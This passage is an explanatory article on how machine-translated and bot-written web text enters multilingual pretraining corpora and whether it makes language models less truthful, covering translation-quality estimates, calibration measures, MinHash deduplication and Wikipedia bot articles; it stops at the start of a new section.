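# Machine-translated web text in pretraining data and its effect on the truthfulness of language models

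## How web text becomes training data, and what truthfulness means for a model

Machine translation (MT), or translation by software, produced much of the web text in many smaller languages. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on web text. A model that answers a question in Swahili or Tamil may therefore have learned part of that language from bad translations. Nobody has yet settled whether this makes its answer less likely to be true.

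Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that machine translation accounts for a large fraction of the web text in languages that have little text online. They warned that training on such text could give "less fluent models with more hallucinations". This was a prediction, since they had measured web text but had not trained a model on it. The risk matters most in languages where developers have little other text to choose from. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have far less than their share.

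### From crawl to corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model receives a huge collection of text, called a corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. This training does not mark sentences as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model of the distribution of language in the corpus, which inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant and removes some of the falsehoods it picked up. Developers who want a model for a particular language can also take an existing model and pretrain it further on text in that language, which researchers call continued pretraining.

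Large training runs use trillions of tokens, and most open corpora get them from Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (Data Science for Social Impact, 2026), a University of Pretoria laboratory's account of its search for training text, reports that only 0.057% of those pages are in an African language. The laboratory pooled the best open collections of African text and got 18.6 billion tokens, of which about 3.5 billion (18.8%) were Swahili. By comparison, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 trillion tokens of English in a corpus that draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive and covers almost 200 languages.

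Most projects use much the same steps to turn a web crawl into a training corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe these steps in *FineWeb2*, a corpus in more than 1,000 languages built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dating from summer 2013 to April 2024. Text extraction removes a web page's code and menus and keeps the running text. Language identification gives each document a language label and a confidence score, and the pipeline drops documents with low scores. For Swahili, the setting that worked best drops almost 65% of documents. Deduplication keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates, since repeats make training less efficient. Quality filtering removes boilerplate and gibberish using rules of thumb, such as how often words repeat or whether a document contains at least two very common words of its language.

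No step in this sequence tests whether a person or a program wrote the text. A machine-translated page with ordinary word lengths and few repetitions is likely to pass such rules.

The corpora for the smallest languages also draw on a narrow range of sites. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Bibles in small languages are translations, though usually made by people. A model's training text can therefore be mostly translated without any machine translation. To blame machine translation for a model's errors, an experimenter has to separate its effects from those of human translation.

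### What translation software leaves behind

Rule-based systems, the oldest generation of MT, combine a bilingual dictionary with explicit grammar rules. *Current LLMs still cannot 'talk much' about grammar modules* (2026) explains that these systems are based on the idea that a word in one language has an equivalent in the other, which the program substitutes according to the rules of syntax. Statistical systems choose the most probable translation based on large collections of text that exist in both languages. Neural systems replace the separate components with one network that learns the whole task from examples. Wang et al. (2025), in *Dual-branch Prompting for Multimodal Machine Translation*, call this change a revolution in the field. General-purpose language models, which are also neural networks, now translate as well.

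The web contains output from each generation of machine translation systems. Free translation has been available online since late 1997, and website owners used whatever system was available at the time, so Thompson and colleagues think much of the machine translation on the web is very poor by modern standards. Google Translate, for example, started in 2006 as a statistical system and became a neural one only in 2016. FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 both came out in 2025, but their web snapshots begin in 2013 and 2012, when older systems were in use. Newer systems don't improve these old translations unless someone translates the pages again.

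*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) presents 600 sentences from film and television subtitles that OPUS-MT, a specialised neural system, translated awkwardly. "This dope watch", meaning a stylish one, became "this drug watch" in Swedish. OPUS-MT translated a remark that a house has "good bones" word for word, which lost the meaning, while GPT-5 conveyed the meaning without using an idiom. Across the set, annotators judged GPT-5's version as good as a human translator's in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. Because the sentences were selected for their awkward translations, these results don't give an error rate for ordinary text.

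Many of the faults in the set are matters of style. Swedish speakers would normally say "something silly happened" rather than "a silly thing happened", so a translator who keeps the English construction writes correct but slightly foreign Swedish. Linguists use the term "translationese" for the systematic differences between translated text and native text, meaning text that a person first wrote in that language. These differences include a narrower vocabulary as well as borrowed constructions, and human translators produce them too. Translationese is not in itself a sign of bad translation or false content, since a page about malaria can be full of it and still be medically accurate. Native speakers also write false claims about malaria in fluent Swahili.

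Language models produce translationese as well. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell human translations from native text and ran it on passages that two models wrote directly in each language. In German, it labelled 60.2% of the passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 as translated. On a more carefully selected set of European Parliament speeches, the classifier detected little or no translationese in the models' English. The experiment cannot show whether the models picked up the style from translated training text or do much of their processing in something close to English and then translate the result.

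One of its results fits poorly with the first explanation. The two models' Greek and Pashto contained less translationese than their German and Spanish. Valentini and colleagues suggest that there may be less translated text in Greek and Pashto to learn from, but this is hard to reconcile with Thompson and colleagues' finding that translations make up a larger share of web text in smaller languages. The Pashto evidence is too weak to settle the question, because the classifier was only 87.5% accurate for that language and the supposedly native sample came from Wikipedia, where some articles may be translations.

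A lower-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many speakers it has. Pashto is an example, with some 45 to 55 million speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of "low-resource". Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers used the number of speakers, or a lack of software tools or trained linguists. Speaker numbers are a poor guide, since Pashto has many speakers and is lower-resource, while Finnish has relatively few and is not counted as low-resource in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023). Many researchers use the 0-to-5 scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), on which Pashto is in class 1 and Greek in class 3.

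### Accuracy, truthfulness, hallucination and calibration

When people complain that a model "makes things up" in some language, they may be referring to any of four properties, and bad training text may affect some of these more than others.

Factual accuracy is the plainest: how many of the model's answers agree with an outside authority, such as an encyclopedia or an answer key.

Truthfulness is how far a model's statements are true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of it, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I don't know" passes. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful without answering any correctly, so the test also scores whether answers are informative. Truthfulness is also distinct from honesty. As *HACK* (2025) restates the difference, an untruthful answer is factually wrong,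 whereas a dishonest one departs from what the model internally "believes".

TruthfulQA's questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that training encourages a model to produce because they are likely in its training text. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave the answer "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people write. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

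Those scores are now out of date, and the test has become less reliable. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that the test's questions have leaked into training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) showed in *Judging by the Cover* that a simple classifier can often pick out the correct answers from six surface features, with no knowledge of the subject. Even a deserved high score shows only that a model avoids common myths. The model can still fabricate facts in free writing, as *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes.

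The idea of an imitative falsehood remains useful for thinking about translated text. If an English page claims that coughing stops a heart attack, an accurate translation will repeat the false claim in Tamil. A poor translation can also create a falsehood that no English page contained, as in the drug watch example, and better translation would prevent only this second kind of error.

From here on, hallucination means a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the text it was given does not support. Bang and colleagues argue for a narrower sense, in which a model hallucinates only when its output is inconsistent with its training data or the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was wrong, but it would not be a hallucination in their sense, because the training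 data supported it. Now suppose a user gives a model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. If the model answers "Paris", it has hallucinated in their sense, even though the Games were held in Paris.

A model that repeats a mistranslated "fact" from its corpus is inaccurate and untruthful, but it has not hallucinated under the narrow definition of hallucination. A benchmark built on that definition could miss the errors that models learn from machine-translated text.

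Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even when every training document is correct. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, less some correction terms, one of which measures miscalibration. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper treats errors copied from the corpus ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate, additional cause. This makes it harder to blame machine translation for hallucinations. A language with little text presumably has many facts that its pages state only once, so a model might hallucinate more in it simply because the language has less text, unless the model can draw on what it learned in English.

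A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that post-training can undo this. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) traces to work from 2015 and 2017. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

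$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.10 for the first group and 0 for the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

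ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. It also depends on how answers are grouped. If 70 of the less confident answers in the example were right, the ECE would be 0.10 with two groups. With all 200 answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) tries to reduce this weakness by choosing the number of groups based on the data. A model that is nearly always right can also get a low ECE by reporting the same high confidence for every answer, but *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that this confidence does not help identify its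 rare mistakes. Comparisons of ECE between languages therefore need accuracy figures as well.

### The three claims behind the worry

The argument that machine-translated web pages make models less truthful rests on three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that machine-translated text is common on the web. The main evidence on this comes from counts of how many web sentences have counterparts in other languages and estimates of how good those translations are. These measurements describe what a crawler can collect, which can differ a lot from what a model finally trains on.

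Researchers can test whether machine-translated text survives filtering by running detectors and filters on text of known origin, or by reading samples from finished corpora. Reading samples gives limited evidence. Native or fluent speakers who inspected samples of HPLT 3.0 marked documents as "unnatural" for several reasons, including very obvious machine translation. Two people judged the Czech sample, and one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural while the other marked 1%. Readers looking for obvious machine translation would also miss good translations.

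The last claim, that machine-translated text makes models less truthful, is the hardest to establish. The best evidence comes from training two models that differ only in the text they learn from, then giving both the same test. Penedo and colleagues used this method to judge each step of their pipeline, but their models were small and their tests measured general ability, not truthfulness. Comparisons of finished models across languages are easier to find but provide weaker evidence, since a model that does worse in Swahili than in English has also had far less Swahili to learn from. No published study appears to trace factual errors in a finished model back to machine-translated pages in its training data.

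Machine-translated text could be harmless, or even useful, even if it is common and hard to detect. HPLT 3.0 uses machine translation of high-quality English documents to make more training text for underrepresented languages. Oepen and colleagues assume that a decent translation of a good page is better than no page. Thompson and colleagues were worried about poor translations of low-quality pages.

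## How much of the web is machine-translated

Few web pages state whether a person or a program translated them, so researchers can't just count the machine-translated ones. Thompson and colleagues made the best-known estimate indirectly. They searched for sentences that exist on the web in more than one language and counted how many languages each appeared in. They then inferred from the quality of the translations that software had produced most of the widely translated text. The counts are useful on their own, but the inference is less secure, especially for the smaller languages, where machine translation causes most concern.

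### Matching sentences across languages

They started with ccMatrix, a public collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. The pairs were found with LASER, a neural network that converts sentences in many languages into lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so searching for close matches between languages finds probable translations. Each pair has a margin score, which is high when the two sentences are much closer to each other than to their other near neighbours.

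ccMatrix stores sentences only in pairs, so it doesn't show how many languages a sentence appears in. To find out, Thompson and colleagues merged pairs that share a sentence. For example, if English "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" and also with Portuguese "olá", the two pairs merge into one group of three sentences. The number of languages in a group is its multi-way parallelism, which is three here.

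The merging program took the pairs in order from highest to lowest margin score. If neither sentence was in the new corpus, the pair started a new group. If one already belonged to a group, the other joined it. If both were already present, the program ignored the pair. This kept each distinct sentence once and reduced 21.7 billion sentences to 7.9 billion. Some groups still contained several versions of a sentence in the same language, mostly with different punctuation or capitalization. Keeping one version per language in each group left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

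### Translated sentences, by language and by group

Thompson and colleagues compared the corpus, before removing near-duplicates, with all the unique sentences in the snapshots. They found that 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had at least one translation. Here, a "translation" is any counterpart in another language, so an English original counts as well as its French version. If the method missed nothing, machine translation could account for at most 17.5% of unique French sentences. The true share would be lower, because the figure includes French originals and human translations, such as the French half of a Canadian government website.

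ccMatrix gives sentence totals for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages, so these data can't show what share of web sentences has a translation in the 36 smallest.

Average parallelism, a measure of how many other languages a translated sentence appears in, was 4.0 in the ten largest languages and 8.6 in the ten smallest. This is likely because a company translating its website into five languages will choose large ones such as Spanish and German, while text tends to reach a small language only when someone translates it into dozens at once. Such text also makes up a larger share of the web in small languages. An article published in 30 languages adds one article to each, but the Swahili web had far fewer articles than the English web to begin with.

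Widely translated sentences also differed from the rest in length, subject and estimated quality, as these results from Thompson and colleagues show:

| Languages in group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Estimated translation quality | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences labelled conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
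| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model trained on human ratings of translations. It compares each translation with its source sentence and doesn't require a correct translation as a reference, so it is practical for very large samples. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions, and the table gives the average.

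### Where the 57% figure comes from

Sentences in groups of three or more languages make up 57.1% of the corpus. Some readers took this figure to be a share of the web. Vice, for example, reported that "most of the internet is translated" and cited the figure as evidence.

The corpus includes only sentences that have a counterpart in another language. About 906 of every 1,000 unique English sentences in the snapshots had no match, so they were left out of the calculation. The 57.1% is the share of matched sentences that appear in at least three languages. It doesn't show how much of the web is translated or who did the translating.

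Counting sentences instead of groups also makes the figure larger. For example, if a corpus has one group of two languages and one group of eight, half of its groups have three or more languages, but that half contains eight of the ten sentences. In the real corpus, only 37.5% of groups have three or more languages.

In the abstract of their August 2024 paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Thompson and colleagues report that machine translation makes up a "large fraction" of web text in lower-resource languages, but they give no percentage.

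### The evidence that software did the translating

Cost suggests that text available in many languages is mostly machine-translated. A publisher might pay people to translate an article into one or two languages, but paying them to translate it into eight or more is expensive, while software can add another language for almost nothing. If software did produce most of the widely translated text, that text should be worse than text translated into only one other language.

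The quality scores fit this prediction, falling in all eight directions by 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 points (Chinese to English). Widely translated sentences are shorter, which could affect the scores, but the decline remained when Thompson and colleagues compared sentences of similar length.

They also had more direct evidence. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, told them about simple rules that detect common plug-ins for translating websites automatically. In lower-resource languages that popular translation systems support, these rules remove most of the translated text collected for ParaCrawl. This was a private remark without figures, but it concerns the relevant languages and doesn't depend on judging quality.

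More fundamentally, the quality scores can't be converted into a share of machine-translated text. An average of 68.3 could come from a mixture of good human translations and very poor machine translations, or from mediocre translations throughout. CometQE may also be less reliable on ordinary web text, since it was trained on ratings from an annual translation competition whose texts cover different subjects. Thompson and colleagues controlled for length but not for subject, which changes a good deal as parallelism rises.

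The merging method could also lower the scores. In the "hello" example, it puts "hola" and "olá" in the same group without checking them against each other. A group of eight or more languages can contain many such pairs, and some will be poor matches even if every translator was human. Widely translated sentences had higher LASER margin scores, which suggests that bad matches aren't the main cause. However, a sentence's margin score reflects only the match that brought it into the group.

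Thompson and colleagues found that LASER gives machine translations higher similarity scores than human ones, which is another explanation for the high margin scores. They compared human translations with translations of the same texts by five online systems. The machine translations scored about 2.8 percentage points higher on average. From English to Japanese, for instance, they scored 82.7% and the human ones 78.8%. This supports the view that widely translated text is machine-made. It also suggests a flaw in the corpus, because a tool that matches machine translations more readily will probably find more of them and miss more human ones.

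High parallelism does not prove that text was machine-translated. The Bible, for example, has been translated into hundreds of languages, mostly by people. In the English sample, the share of sentences about religion rose from 3.4% in two-language groups to 5.4% in groups of eight or more. Religious text is too small a part of that sample to explain the general pattern, but it could matter much more in a particular small language.

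A larger gap in the evidence is that all eight directions connect just five languages: English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Thompson and colleagues chose these directions because CometQE was trained on ratings for those language pairs and should therefore be most accurate there. They did not measure quality for Swahili, Tamil or any other lower-resource language. They base their conclusion about such languages on three findings: most translated sentences in those languages belong to groups of three or more, widely translated text in high-resource languages looks machine-made, and a large fraction of all sentences in the lower-resource languages has a translation. The last finding comes from the 54 languages with known totals, so it is an extrapolation for the 36 smallest languages.

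That extrapolation is reasonable for languages where translation software was available. If anything, the software of the time was probably worse in languages with little training text. As Thompson and colleagues say, the extrapolation should not extend to languages that translation systems didn't support. The 90 languages in their data are among the most common on the web, whereas FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000.

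### Which sentence came first

The groups don't indicate which sentence is the original. If each group contains at most one original, then at least 4.2 billion of the 6.4 billion matched sentences, or about 66%, are translations by a person or a program. This percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole. The assumption of at most one original per group can also fail for short sentences, because people write "hello" and "hola" without translating anything, yet the method would group them.

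Sampling and matching add errors in opposite directions. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and websites often link to their own translations, so the snapshots may contain a larger share of translated pages than the web does. But LASER misses more matches in lower-resource languages, and ccMatrix's fast search misses some in every language. It isn't clear which errors are larger.

### Cheap articles in English

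If websites translate text in bulk, the text they choose affects what a model learns from it. Thompson and colleagues asked professional linguists to sort 10,000 random English sentences from the corpus into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion was the largest topic at every level of parallelism, and it grew from 22.5% of sentences in two-language groups to 40.1% in groups of eight or more languages. Business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, and law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%.

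Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for 100 of the widely translated conversation and opinion sentences. The vast majority came from articles that seemed to need little expertise or effort to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, and six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles were probably first written in English. The researchers inferred from this that publishers produce cheap English articles to earn advertising revenue, then machine-translate them to earn more in other languages.

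The web search is the strongest part of this argument, although 100 sentences on one topic are a small sample. Thompson and colleagues call the search a limited investigation and don't assume that other topics or languages follow the same pattern. They also inferred the advertising motive from the kind of article, without tracing the websites' owners or income.

The growth of the "conversation and opinion" topic is harder to interpret because the label was very broad. The linguists' instructions applied it to a sentence about a warrior who trusted his own abilities, which reads like fiction. Many of the 100 sentences had only five to ten words, which may be too few to identify a more specific subject. Widely translated sentences are shorter, so some of the rise from 22.5% to 40.1% could come from the difficulty of labelling them. Short, general sentences are also more likely to match something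 in many languages by chance.

If the explanation is right, even perfect Swahili translations of such articles would fill a Swahili corpus with generic advice written for English readers. The same article may also appear on many sites in one language, but this method removes most of that repetition by keeping each distinct sentence only once.

### Estimates since 2024

Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public corpus on which to repeat the count. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what share of the whole web, or of the web in any lower-resource language, is machine-translated. Newer figures cover English, a few regions, or broader categories of low-quality or machine-generated text.

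The closest thing to a direct estimate is for English. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort documents into types such as narrative, opinion and machine-translated text, and it labelled 3.3% of the English documents as machine-translated. The pipeline had already removed pages whose code indicated machine translation, so this is the share in a cleaned training corpus, not on the web as a whole. The figure could also be too low because another 23.6% of the documents received more than one label, and some of those may be machine-translated. Most importantly, 3.3% is a poor guide to the share in other languages, because much of the web's bulk translation seems to start from English.

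For smaller languages, Burchell and colleagues offer only the judgments of human readers, who inspected documents in 22 languages and found that about 10% looked unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages. For HPLT 3.0, the next version of the corpus, Oepen and colleagues published a 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural documents in each language. The interval was 0–5% for Yoruba and 1–6% for Hindi, compared with 13–23% for Japanese and 24–30% for Czech, whereas one might expect high rates in the smaller languages if machine translation dominated them.

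These results don't refute Thompson and colleagues. The readers saw only text that had passed the corpus filters, and they also marked keyword lists and boilerplate as unnatural. Different readers judged different languages, and their standards can vary widely, as the disagreement over the Czech sample shows. Still, the inspection doesn't support the idea that the Yoruba part of that corpus is full of obvious machine translation.

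*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compared web corpora of South Slavic languages from 2021–22 and 2024. For the western languages of the group, such as Croatian, Serbian and Slovenian, people inspected the 250 websites that supplied the most text and rejected those whose content was mostly machine-translated, automatically generated or badly garbled. The rejected sites had supplied about 1% of all texts in the earlier corpora and 15% in the later ones.

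Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think the likely cause of the increase is easier access to tools that generate text. Their figures do not separate translations from text that a program wrote from scratch, so the 15% is not a measure of machine translation alone. Part of the increase may come from wider checking, because the earlier inspection covered only Slovenian and Croatian. The figure also leaves out any bad text on sites below the top 250.

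The same comparison shows how quickly measurements of the web go out of date. On average, 82% of the texts in the 2024 corpora were not in the earlier ones. If other languages change at a similar speed, much of the text that Thompson and colleagues counted is probably no longer on the live web. But it may still be in training data, since corpora such as FineWeb2 include snapshots from those years.

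The snapshots behind ccMatrix also end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Several recent studies have measured text from language models, which they generally call AI-generated text. In the largest, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period, 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

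Such figures differ between studies even for English. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026. A month earlier, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, had found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Pangram's open detector. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined it with another detector and corrected for the AI text that both detectors miss.

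New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages in their samples gave any date. Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reported 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

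None of these percentages can be used as an estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated, partly because AI text and machine translation are distributed differently across languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 17.0% of pages without any English, about half the rate for English-only pages, whereas machine translation seems to be most concentrated in small languages. Their estimate for non-English pages is also much less certain. In tests, the detector caught only 36% of AI-generated texts in languages other than English, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

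The method also misses older machine translation. Visokay and colleagues assumed that practically no page from before 2022 contained AI text, and used those pages to measure the detectors' false alarm rates. The Pangram detector flagged 28.5% of the early pages that combined English with another language. They counted all of these as false alarms and suspect that website templates set the detector off. A page that Google Translate produced in 2019 would therefore count as human-written even if the detector flagged it.

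## Duplicates, reprints and bot-written pages in small languages

Thompson and colleagues counted each distinct sentence once, so their figures don't show how much web text is repeated within a single language. Corpus builders usually handle this repetition with deduplication, which removes a lot of bot-written text but leaves most machine translation in place.

An exact copy matches another page character for character, as when a crawler saves an unchanged page twice. A near-duplicate differs slightly, perhaps in its date or its menu. Many near-duplicates are reprints, such as agency stories that newspapers run under their own headlines, or articles that some websites scrape from other sites to attract visitors. To make template pages, somebody writes a few sentences with gaps, and a program called a bot fills the gaps from a database. This can produce thousands of village articles that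 differ only in a name and some numbers. A translated copy has the same content as a page in another language but hardly any of the same words.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Comparing every page in a web crawl with every other to find duplicates would take far too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each page with a short list of numbers that is much quicker to compare. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a European Portuguese corpus, calls MinHash the standard approach for large datasets.

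The program first cuts each text into overlapping word sequences. With sequences of three words, "The town lies in the northern part of the province" gives eight of them: "the town lies", "town lies in", "lies in the" and so on. Suppose a second page has the same sentence with "southern" in place of "northern". The two pages share five sequences, and each has three of its own, which makes 11 different sequences in total. Their Jaccard similarity is the shared part divided by the total:

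$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

Next, a hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number from each page. Each of the 11 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two pages' minima match only when that sequence is one of the five they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/11, which is the pages' Jaccard similarity. With 112 hash functions, each page gets a signature of 112 numbers, and the two signatures should agree in about 51 places.

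Comparing all the signatures would still be slow, so the program looks for partial matches. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used sequences of five words and divided each signature into 14 buckets of eight numbers. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

The probability that two pages match is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85, so the rule acts as an approximate threshold. The program then groups matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each.

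Text length strongly affects whether MinHash detects a near-duplicate. The two sentences about the town share only one five-word sequence out of 11, so MinHash would almost never match them. A 500-word news story has 496 such sequences. If another site reprints it under a new 20-word header, the similarity is 496/516, or 0.96, and MinHash will almost certainly find the copy.

MinHash can't match a page with its translation. "El pueblo está en la parte norte de la provincia" means the same as the first sentence about the town, but the two share no word sequence, so their similarity is zero. Names and numbers often stay the same in translation, but seldom five in a row. Penedo and colleagues also ran the program on each language separately, so it never compared a page with its translation. If a publisher translates an article into 30 languages, one copy can remain in each of 30 corpora. Within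 a language, MinHash would find two copies of the same translation. But if two websites put the same English article through different translation systems, the wording may differ enough for both versions to remain.

### Repetition in web corpora

The amount of repetition in a corpus depends partly on which pages its builders compared. HPLT 2.0 was deduplicated only within each crawl or collection, so an unchanged page could appear again if a later crawl also captured it. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues compared pages across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese, where this would have taken too much computing. The average share of unique segments (pieces of text such as sentences or headings) rose from 52% to 73%, and the increase was generally larger for small and medium-sized languages. Some repetition remains because the deduplication method, MinHash, compares whole documents,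 and different documents can contain the same headings and stock phrases.

The change also showed how much repeated crawling had inflated Wikipedia's share. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages in HPLT 2.0, but in only seven in HPLT 3.0.

Deduplication did much less to reduce religious text. In both versions, biblical websites are a large part of the data for smaller languages, and in HPLT 3.0 they supply more than half the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African. Two chapters of the Bible are different texts, so a duplicate filter does not remove either. FineWeb2's heavy dependence on Bible and Wikipedia sites may also come partly from its language identifier. Penedo and colleagues point out that the Bible was often the only clean text available for training the identifier on a small language. An identifier trained this way may recognise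 scripture better than other kinds of text, such as football reports.

Duplicated text isn't necessarily poor text. Penedo and colleagues checked what share of French pages their quality filters rejected at each level of duplication. The filters rejected an above-average share of pages with no duplicates and of the most heavily copied pages, but a smaller share of pages with a moderate number of copies. Most other languages they checked showed a similar pattern.

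### Bots and templates on Wikipedia

Developers often treat Wikipedia text as clean. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026) tested this assumption by cleaning every edition except the English one as if it were an ordinary web crawl. They deleted characters in scripts that the edition's language doesn't officially use, removed articles with identical text, and then used MinHash to remove near-duplicates, which were articles with a Jaccard similarity above 0.85 to another.

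The three steps removed 29.36% of articles but only 11.68% of characters. MinHash alone removed 28.33% of articles and 8.18% of characters, so the articles it removed were mostly short. The largest losses were in some of the largest editions. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles to MinHash. Vietnamese lost 58% of 1.3 million, Swedish 47% of 2.6 million and Dutch 35% of 2.1 million.

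Exact copies made up only about 1% of articles overall, but almost 60% of the Yoruba edition. Many of those pages contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference"). In the edition in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 articles about different municipalities had identical text. Article counts can therefore greatly overstate how much useful training text a language has.

Bot-written articles account for much of the near-duplication. Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) used account registrations and other metadata to estimate that bots wrote 99% of articles in Cebuano, 90% in Waray (another Philippine language) and 68% in Swedish. Using these estimates, Tatariya and colleagues found that, across all editions, those with more bot-written articles tended to lose more to MinHash, with a correlation of 0.63. According to *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*, a post on OpenAI's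 community forum, nearly all the Cebuano pages came from lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson. It combined a few hundred sentence patterns with public databases to make statements such as "The X is a Y in the Z family".

Some bots write articles by filling a sentence pattern with facts from a database. This isn't machine translation, since there is no source article to translate. If the pattern is grammatical and the database is right, the article will be correct, though dull. But an error in the pattern will appear in every article that uses it, and an outdated database will give outdated facts.

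Whether a filter catches template pages depends on its settings. Tatariya and colleagues cite articles about regions of the Philippines in Pangasinan, another language of that country. The articles differ only in the region's name, its area and two census figures. Yet those on Central Visayas and the Ilocos Region share only 13 of 41 five-word sequences, a similarity of 0.32. Under FineWeb2's settings, the pair would have roughly a one in 700 chance of being matched as duplicates. Tatariya and colleagues' filter did catch these articles, so it presumably measures similarity differently. Such differences make duplicate rates from different pipelines hard to compare.

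### What models lose when the duplicates go

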